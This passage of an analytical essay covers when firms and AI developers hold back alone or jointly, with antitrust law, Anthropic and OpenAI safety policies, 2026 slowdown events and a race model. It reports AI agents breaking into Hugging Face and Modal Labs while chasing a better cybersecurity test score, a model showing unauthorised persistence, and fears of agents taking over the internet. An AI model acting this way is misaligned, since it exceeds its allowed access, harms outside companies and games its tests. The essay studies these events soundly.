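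Even after the increase, antibiotic sales per kilogram of chicken were less than half of what they had been in 2016. The share of chickens given antibiotics in the hatchery fell from 90% in 2013 to less than 1% in 2024, according to USPOULTRY's figures, which come from the farms themselves. The harm from chicken farming therefore very probably fell, though nobody has measured how many resistant infections this prevented. Lawmakers have not required all producers to meet the companies' standards. Farm Forward and 64 other groups asked the FDA in June 2026 to set reduction targets for each kind of livestock, and it had not replied by late October.

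### Chipotle's beef

Famous examples make restraint look more likely to spread than it is, because firms that act alone are soon forgotten. An unbiased estimate would have to start from a list of first movers compiled when they made their announcements. It would also have to check what firms did afterwards, since the rapid spread of written policies, as among AI developers after 2023, doesn't show that conduct changed.

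The restaurant chain Chipotle applied strict antibiotic standards to beef as well as chicken, but few other chains followed. In 2019, Chipotle and Panera had grades in the A range for their beef, while fifteen other chains got an F for having no public policy (CIDRAP, 2019). Panera's overall grade later dropped to a D.

Several bigger chains promised to change and then did not report doing so. Sentient's *McDonald’s, Subway and Taco Bell Fail to Meet Antibiotic Reduction Commitments* reports that Subway pledged in 2015 to serve only beef and pork raised without routine antibiotics by 2025, and hoped that others would "follow our lead". Subway has not said whether it met the goal. McDonald's was supposed to set targets by 2020 for reducing antibiotics in beef, but in 2022 it replaced them with vaguer "responsible use targets". All three chains had kept their promises on chicken, so they were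 not simply indifferent. Cattle grow more slowly than chickens and have more chances to fall ill, which makes antibiotics harder to give up.

In 2024 cattle accounted for 41% of the medically important antibiotics sold for American livestock, and chickens for 4%. Chickens' share is low partly because chicken producers had already cut back, but most of the remaining use is in industries where few producers have followed the first ones to do so.

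## Agreements among competitors to hold back, and competition law

An agreement lets firms stop together when none of them will go first, as in the fourth industry of the threshold model. It also makes their restraint more effective, because only outsiders or members that cheat would replace the sales the firms give up.

The displacement formula shows how much this matters. If the members supply a share m of the market, outsiders supply the remaining 1 − m, and only their response counts:

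L = s(1 − m) / (s(1 − m) + d)

With the earlier elasticities (s = 1 and d = 0.5) and a modest cut in output, L is 0.67 for a small firm acting alone, 0.17 for members with 90% of the market, and zero if the whole industry joins. These figures assume that expanding is as hard for outsiders as for members. If new factories were easy to build and the outsiders' supply elasticity were 10, L for members with 90% of the market would rise to 0.67, the same as for a small firm acting alone.

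### Coverage, monitoring and a penalty

The other problem is cheating, since a member earns the most by selling while the rest hold back. Suppose each firm earns 10 a year while everyone keeps the agreement and 6 a year if it collapses. A firm that cheats earns 16 a year until the others notice and start selling again. If they notice after one year, the cheat gains 6 in that year and loses 4 in every later year, a loss with a present value of 36 at a discount factor of 0.9. If they take five years to notice, the present value of the gain rises to about 24.6 and that of the loss falls to about 23.6, so cheating is slightly more profitable than keeping the agreement.

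An agreement therefore needs to cover most possible suppliers, and it needs a way to detect cheating quickly and penalties that deter it. In this example the only penalty is that everyone resumes, which brings the harm back. A penalty aimed only at the cheat, such as a lost contract, avoids that. The threat to resume is also weak in a race, because a company that cheats for a year may gain a lead that its rivals can't close.

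The firms must also prefer joint restraint to the alternative, which is why the example gives them 10 instead of 6. They might prefer it because of their consciences, because they fear a boycott, or because scarcity raises prices. A price cartel needs coverage, monitoring and penalties too, and its members would have an incentive to call it restraint.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In April 2006 Greenpeace linked soy from newly cleared Amazon land to the chicken sold by McDonald's in Europe. That July, the members of Brazil's two main associations of soy traders, ABIOVE and ANEC, agreed not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared from then on, a cut-off date they later moved to 2008. The members handled about 90% of the region's soy, so farmers they refused had few other buyers. Satellite images showed which farms grew soy on newly cleared land, and the traders stopped buying from them.

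In *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015), Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues found that in the two years before the traders' agreement, nearly 30% of the growth in the Amazon's soy area came from clearing forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1%. But the Brazilian government was cracking down on deforestation in the same years, so this comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to the agreement.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to isolate the moratorium's effect. They compared land suitable and unsuitable for soy, before and after 2006, in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium did not apply. They estimate that it prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, give or take 9,000. The comparison overstates the benefit if some farmers cleared land in the Cerrado instead.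 The researchers also concluded that the agreement depended on the government's satellite monitoring and land registries.

The traders gave up little business under the moratorium because farmers could plant soy on old pasture, and the Amazon's soy area more than quadrupled. The rules applied only to the field where the soy grew, so a farmer could clear forest elsewhere on the same property and still sell to the traders. Gibbs and colleagues counted more than 600 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally, while the traders had excluded only 115 farms for breaking the moratorium.

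Farmers complained that the traders had banned legal land clearing, since Amazon landowners may generally clear up to a fifth of their property. In August 2025 investigators at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against the two associations and 30 companies and ordered them to suspend the moratorium. The investigators objected to competitors jointly setting terms of purchase and sharing sensitive commercial information. A federal judge blocked the order a week later. CADE's tribunal then postponed the suspension until January 2026, and in November 2025 a Supreme Court justice, Flávio Dino, put all the proceedings on hold.

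A tax law ended the traders' participation before anyone had ruled on the competition case. From 1 January 2026, Mato Grosso could deny tax breaks to companies whose agreements went beyond what environmental law required. Within days, ABIOVE announced it was withdrawing. Each member can still refuse soy from cleared land on its own, but a farmer it turns away may now find another buyer. The effect on the forest will take time to measure, partly because farmers often use new land as pasture before they plant soy.

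### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its first years the programme required no outside inspections, and the association expelled no member for falling short.

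*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's releases, weighted by toxicity, with those of similar plants. Members of the industry's self-regulation programme were dirtier than non-members to begin with and improved no faster. Some results suggested that they improved more slowly. One explanation is that the programme attracted firms with bad records, which could share the industry's better reputation without paying for a cleanup.

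The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that it cut accidents at members' plants by roughly 70% between 1988 and 2001. An explosion stops production and injures the company's own staff, so managers have reason to follow good advice about preventing one. They have much less reason to spend money on pollution that drifts beyond the plant. An agreement without penalties may therefore be enough to spread useful knowledge, but not to make firms accept a cost they would rather avoid. Both studies have to account for members having chosen to join, and the accident study relies on statistical assumptions about why they did.

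The soy traders refused to buy from farms that broke the rules, and most of the traders faced the same angry customers in Europe. Responsible Care had neither feature. Two cases can't show which feature mattered more, and the traders also had an easier task because plenty of cleared land was available.

### Safety as a defence in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that the companies cannot defend them as justified.

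The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society defended the rule by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

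The Court reasoned that customers who are free to compare offers will consider quality and safety as well as price. That reasoning is less convincing when the danger falls on outsiders, such as the people who later drive across a badly designed bridge. But the Court added that even if competition sometimes has bad results, the Act doesn't let judges ask whether competition is good or bad. Anyone who thinks an industry is too dangerous for competition has to persuade Congress. The ruling still leaves room for professional and technical standards, which courts can examine under the rule of reason.

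### The European guidance of 2023

The European Commission is more open to such agreements. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability, which covers social aims such as human rights as well as the environment. Companies that agree on a sustainability standard are unlikely to face action if the process is open to all competitors, nobody has to adopt the standard and members may exceed it. They must not share more sensitive information than necessary. The standard must also either leave prices and quality largely unaffected or involve firms with no more than 20% of the market.

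An agreement that restricts competition can still qualify for an exemption if its benefits require the restriction, consumers receive a fair share of them and some competition remains. Benefits to society count mainly when the people who receive them are largely the same people who pay for the product. Cleaner fuel can meet this test because the drivers who buy it also breathe the cleaner air. If European shoppers pay more for cotton grown abroad with less water, the benefit wouldn't count, because they gain nothing from the fuller rivers there.

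Under the overlap rule, it would be hard to count the protection of a distant forest as a benefit to the soy traders' customers. An agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe would satisfy the rule much more easily, because the customers would be among the victims. It is less clear whether AI safety counts as sustainability, and a pause covering all the leading developers would far exceed the 20% limit, so it would need the full exemption.

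### A joint pause by AI developers

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume once adequate safeguards were in place. The proposal deliberately leaves open how dangerous a model must be to fail and which models count as "similar". A narrow definition of "similar" would let companies continue nearly the same work, while a broad one could halt a rival's harmless product.

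In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) assessed how the scheme's four versions would fare under American law.

| Version | What the companies commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Shared auditor** | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor and pauses if the auditor reports a failure, even a rival's | Uncertain; it may work like a joint limit on output |
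| **Pausing agreement** | A contract with each other to test, notify and pause | High; a court could find it illegal *per se* |
| **Legal requirement** | Obeying a law that requires the pause | None |

Monitoring and penalties increase the legal risk. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes, outside investigators with access to documents and staff, and liability for breach of contract. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that such features also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. An arrangement like Responsible Care is therefore less risky under American law than one like the Soy Moratorium, although the evidence suggests that the second design works better when restraint costs money. Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same, and a pause on those terms would carry this legal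 risk.

A court might be more lenient than the engineers' case suggests. Judges have sometimes declined to apply the *per se* rule to arrangements they had little experience with, and Felstead thinks the catastrophic danger to outsiders might sway them. But a company's lawyers have to consider that private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves the agreement.

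It is hard to tell how much cooperation competition law has prevented. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared regulators. They might equally have wanted to protect their trade secrets.

### The request for a waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

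On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin work that would give others confidence in its safety, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Both could be right, because a company can let in outside evaluators without any agreement with its rivals, while a joint limit on the speed of development would require one.

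Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

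The plaintiffs must show that there was an agreement. They rely heavily on public statements, including endorsements of Amodei's essay by Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all within a day. But endorsing an idea doesn't commit anyone to a particular pace, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that rivals don't make an agreement merely by acting alike. The allegations about private contacts could matter more. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the complaint describes a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that three of the companies had been working together for several weeks. What they discussed would then be crucial, because sharing test methods is much easier to defend than setting release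 dates.

The plaintiffs also have to show a loss. Nobody raised the price of a subscription, so they argue that customers are paying the same for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. They concede that the effect hasn't yet reached the products on sale, since models take months to develop. This makes their claim for damages look weak at present, but it is less of a problem for their other request, an order to stop the alleged agreement.

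No company had responded to the complaint by 3 October. Responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December 2026. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement in which AI staff asked for government help to slow down, so companies may become more careful about what their employees sign.

### Exemption, guidance or a legal duty

Congress could remove the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. It could also extend existing protections. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and spares the ventures triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable limits tied to specific dangers. A 2015 law exempts companies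 from antitrust liability when they share information about cyberattacks, and Congress could write a similar exemption for sharing information about AI risks.

Regulators can act faster. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Felstead wants new guidelines to set out when an agreement to pause could be judged under the rule of reason.

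Guidance would help with shared testing and reports of accidents. It would do less for a joint pause, because guidance doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. Companies that wanted to promise each other a pause, with penalties for breaking it, would still need Congress to protect them.

### Would a safety agreement protect the leading companies?

The main objection to an exemption is that the leading AI companies could use it to benefit themselves, by agreeing to release models less often while charging the same, or by setting safety standards that only a rich company can meet. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, doesn't dispute that AI is dangerous. He argues that it "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between these companies control safety.

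A pause can help outsiders compete by giving them time to catch up, but only if some outsider is close enough to do so. When only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, all of them can slow down together without losing customers to anyone else. Wider coverage makes a pause more effective, but it also better protects participants from competition. A standard that becomes law raises the same concern, because it binds newcomers who had no part in writing it.

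The other reply is that careful design can limit the abuse. Felstead opposes any general exemption and wants conditions that stop a safety agreement from becoming a cover for ordinary collusion. An independent auditor could decide when a pause starts and ends, so the companies never need to discuss prices or release plans with each other. The terms could be made public and could expire unless a regulator renews them. An outsider could also check whether the companies used the pause to fix the danger that triggered it.

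Supervision matters because technical talks between competitors can lower standards as well as raise them. In meetings about cleaning up diesel engines, three German carmakers agreed to keep their exhaust-fluid tanks small. The European Commission fined two of them a total of €875 million in 2021 and spared the third, Daimler, because it had revealed the cartel.

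## What AI developers did when rivals pressed ahead

AI developers have no antitrust exemption for a joint pause, so a company that holds back usually does so alone, while its rivals are free to carry on. Several companies have held back anyway. Their rivals responded in very different ways, and some of these companies kept to their decision while others did not.

### Google and military contracts

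When Google let its Project Maven contract run out in 2019, Palantir, a data analysis company that already worked for American intelligence agencies, took over much of the work. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven software.

In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary security approvals. Microsoft won the contract, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal dispute. In 2022, Google accepted a share of the replacement contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

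In February 2025, Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons. It had returned to large military contracts more than two years earlier. Its rivals moved in the same direction in 2024. OpenAI lifted its general ban on military use in January, and Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence agencies in November.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google defended the change in a blog post by pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Their argument was mainly about rival countries. The prospect of losing business to other companies may also have influenced Google, as may the new Trump administration, which had revoked its predecessor's main order on AI safety two weeks earlier. Because Google's promise lasted almost seven years, it is hard to attribute its end to any one rival.

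### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human involvement.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. The company refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, though some had up to six months to switch. Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

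Rivals were ready to take its place. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the deadline. Sam Altman said OpenAI's agreement included the same two limits, but it also allowed all lawful uses, so it was unclear how much the limits added to existing law. After criticism, OpenAI renegotiated the wording on surveillance within days, and Altman admitted the company had rushed.

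Anthropic kept its limits and went to court in March, where the first rulings were mixed. Its refusal seems to have pleased some of the public. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relays reporting by Axios. Downloads of a free app are a poor measure of revenue, so this doesn't show that the refusal paid for itself.

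The pressure on Anthropic came from a government customer. Competition mattered because the government could hardly have threatened to leave if it had only one possible supplier. This closely resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's case of a buyer who wants a less strict supplier, except that a lower price would not have settled the dispute.

### Safety policies with clauses about rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to continue training or deploying a model without stricter safeguards if the model became dangerous enough, for instance if it could help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

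In a post about the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) counts these frameworks as a success for its "race to the top", the idea that one company's good practice pushes others to match it. The order of events is consistent with that explanation, but governments were also asking for such policies. Britain asked the leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul, a few days after DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies promised to have one.

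The companies then began to add clauses about rivals to their policies. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would then be small. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, saying that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

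Both clauses apply the replaceability claim to safety, on the reasoning that one company's safeguards achieve less once someone else has created the danger. OpenAI's last condition keeps its standards above its rival's, but they can still fall if the rival's are low enough.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version describes the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the risks of Anthropic's models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The 2024 footnote had already weakened that commitment. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

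The main reason Anthropic gave resembles the argument about leakage. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but said it wanted to prepare.

The post that introduced the new version gives further reasons, starting with ambiguous test results. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

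Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards may be beyond any single company. RAND, an American research organisation, judged in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Ambiguous tests and determined state hackers would be problems even for a company with no competitors, but it could wait for better tests and better security. Waiting is harder when rivals may pull ahead, so competition probably helps explain why Anthropic responded to these problems by weakening its promise.

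Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the companies for the race they now cite. He told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, according to Atlas Daily. Anthropic answers part of this criticism by pointing out that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But those laws do not require developers to pause.

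In the same week, Anthropic gave up a promise about the pace of development because of its rivals and accepted the loss of government business to keep its limits on how its AI could be used. It lost a customer by keeping those limits, but it could have lost its place among the leading developers if it had kept the promise.

### The three commitments about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out what the company commits to do in three situations. The first commitment depends on how far behind rivals are rather than on whether they hold back.

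| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| **It has a clear lead.** It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will. | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| **Its competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
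| **A competitor has a better safeguard.** There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition puts the most pressure on a company. The second also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to prevent it from applying. If all developers adopted only that commitment, each would wait for the others, as in the threshold model where every firm is willing to stop but none will go first.

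The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, a term for which Anthropic has set a high threshold. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress run out.

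The commitments set a minimum. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 of the policy it says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This leaves Anthropic to decide at the time whether to pause, whereas the original policy was meant to settle that in advance.

### Limited releases and OpenAI's training halt

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The company decided against a general release and gave access to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws first.

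A week later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model adapted for security work, to vetted defenders instead of taking the opportunity to sell a similar model to everyone. OpenAI may have been imitating its rival, but both companies had their own reasons to be careful. A model that helps criminals break into customers' systems would be bad for its maker, and defenders are paying customers too.

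According to Axios, the announcement of Mythos jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. By late June, the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). From then on, a limited release was no longer good evidence of a company's own restraint.

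OpenAI next slowed down after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident it disclosed on 21 July. The agents had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

In early August, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra and could not rule out that it had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in the company's framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI halted any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

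On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the break-ins and the Astra results as reasons for changing the company's pace of development. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

OpenAI made these decisions while competing closely with Anthropic, and it didn't invoke the clause about careless rivals, so stronger competition doesn't rule out a unilateral pause. But the company had just lost control of its own agents, and its later measures suggest it worried this would happen again. Fortune (2026) describes new monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity by a model and stops the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in time. A company that expects another accident has a selfish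 reason to slow down, whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic also tightened its controls that summer. It built a similar tool and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all.

### The calls to slow down on 12 September

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Dario Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication. Musk's support was surprising because his company, SpaceXAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

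Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about the risk. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The break-ins had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

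This explanation is plausible, since both developments were recent and the companies had already changed some of their practices. But the executives were also under political pressure. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and some members of Congress wanted a vote on AI before then. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it hadn't chosen. Both explanations can be true, and neither depends on competition having weakened.

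Competition did affect what the companies were willing to promise alone. Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators offices, laptops and much the same access as employees. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises, but letting them in doesn't slow development. The second step, limits on the pace of progress, depended on other companies and help from democratic governments. The third depended on China, and Amodei argued that American developers could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

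David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they only wanted rules in their own favour, or were playing election politics.

### What the companies have done since

Sixteen days later, on 28 September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar." Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The meeting gave OpenAI a reason to look careful, but the concerns Jain described were specific and similar to what had gone wrong in July.

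A joint limit has been harder to arrange. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicts that the companies will struggle to agree on one.

OpenAI followed Anthropic in making a promise about evaluators, but so far it has delivered a weaker version, and with encouragement from the government. Altman called Amodei's promise a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the research groups METR and Apollo Research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI described the arrangement as a first phase and linked it to the White House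 Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the government had encouraged similar steps across the industry. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan on 12 September without making a comparable promise.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition for workers spreads good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies, he writes, then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He also suspects that some candidates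 mention a practice to seem a good fit.

The same essay, published on 30 November, announced Anthropic's largest concession on speed so far. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

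A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a typical lead is three months, the delay uses up about half of it. None of the three commitments about competitors in Anthropic's written policy seems to have required the delay, because a lead that small is hardly a clear one and nobody has shown that all of Anthropic's competitors have contained the risk.

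Anthropic probably had mixed reasons for the delay. More than 100 people had protested outside its offices on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares still rose by about 7% when the market opened. But rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

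Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The shorter wait is partly an experiment, but it is less than a quarter of what Amodei would accept if his rivals had to wait too. That difference is the clearest sign of how much competition still limits what Anthropic will do alone.

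## Whether one AI developer achieves anything by stopping alone

Anthropic loses time by waiting 14 days, and lost time is harder to make up than lost money. A factory that fits a filter pays a little more per unit and can still cut its price to keep customers, but an AI developer that waits a month can't recover that time. If the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system gets most of the profit, or a lead that nobody can close, a developer could lose almost everything through a short delay.

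Nobody knows whether there will be a single winner. Several developers have sold similar models side by side for years, and people who expect this to change mainly argue that AI will speed up its own development, so that small leads grow. The harm also differs from that of oil or cigarettes, where rivals can replace withdrawn supply year after year, because someone only has to build an uncontrollable AI once. If a rival would eventually build one anyway, a developer that stops alone can affect only when that happens and how careful the builder is.

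### The 2013 race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Three quantities describe the teams:

- c is a team's skill, a random number between 0 and µ (mu).
- s is its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

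Each team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of safety, s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Skill mostly decides the race when µ, the maximum possible skill, is large, but a team can easily win by reducing safety when µ is small.

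Suppose that n teams compete and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because it matters who wins only if the AI works. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

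s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, every team chooses precautions of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

If every team knows the others' skill, the leader sets its precautions, s, equal to its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, s is 0.4. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to 0.2. It would gain nothing by doing so, because it values a rival's success half as much as its own, which makes a 20% chance of its own success worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader's.

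In the third version, each team knows only its own skill. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e set to 0.5.

| | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any team's skill** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| **Each team knows its own skill** | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| **Everyone knows everyone's skill** | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

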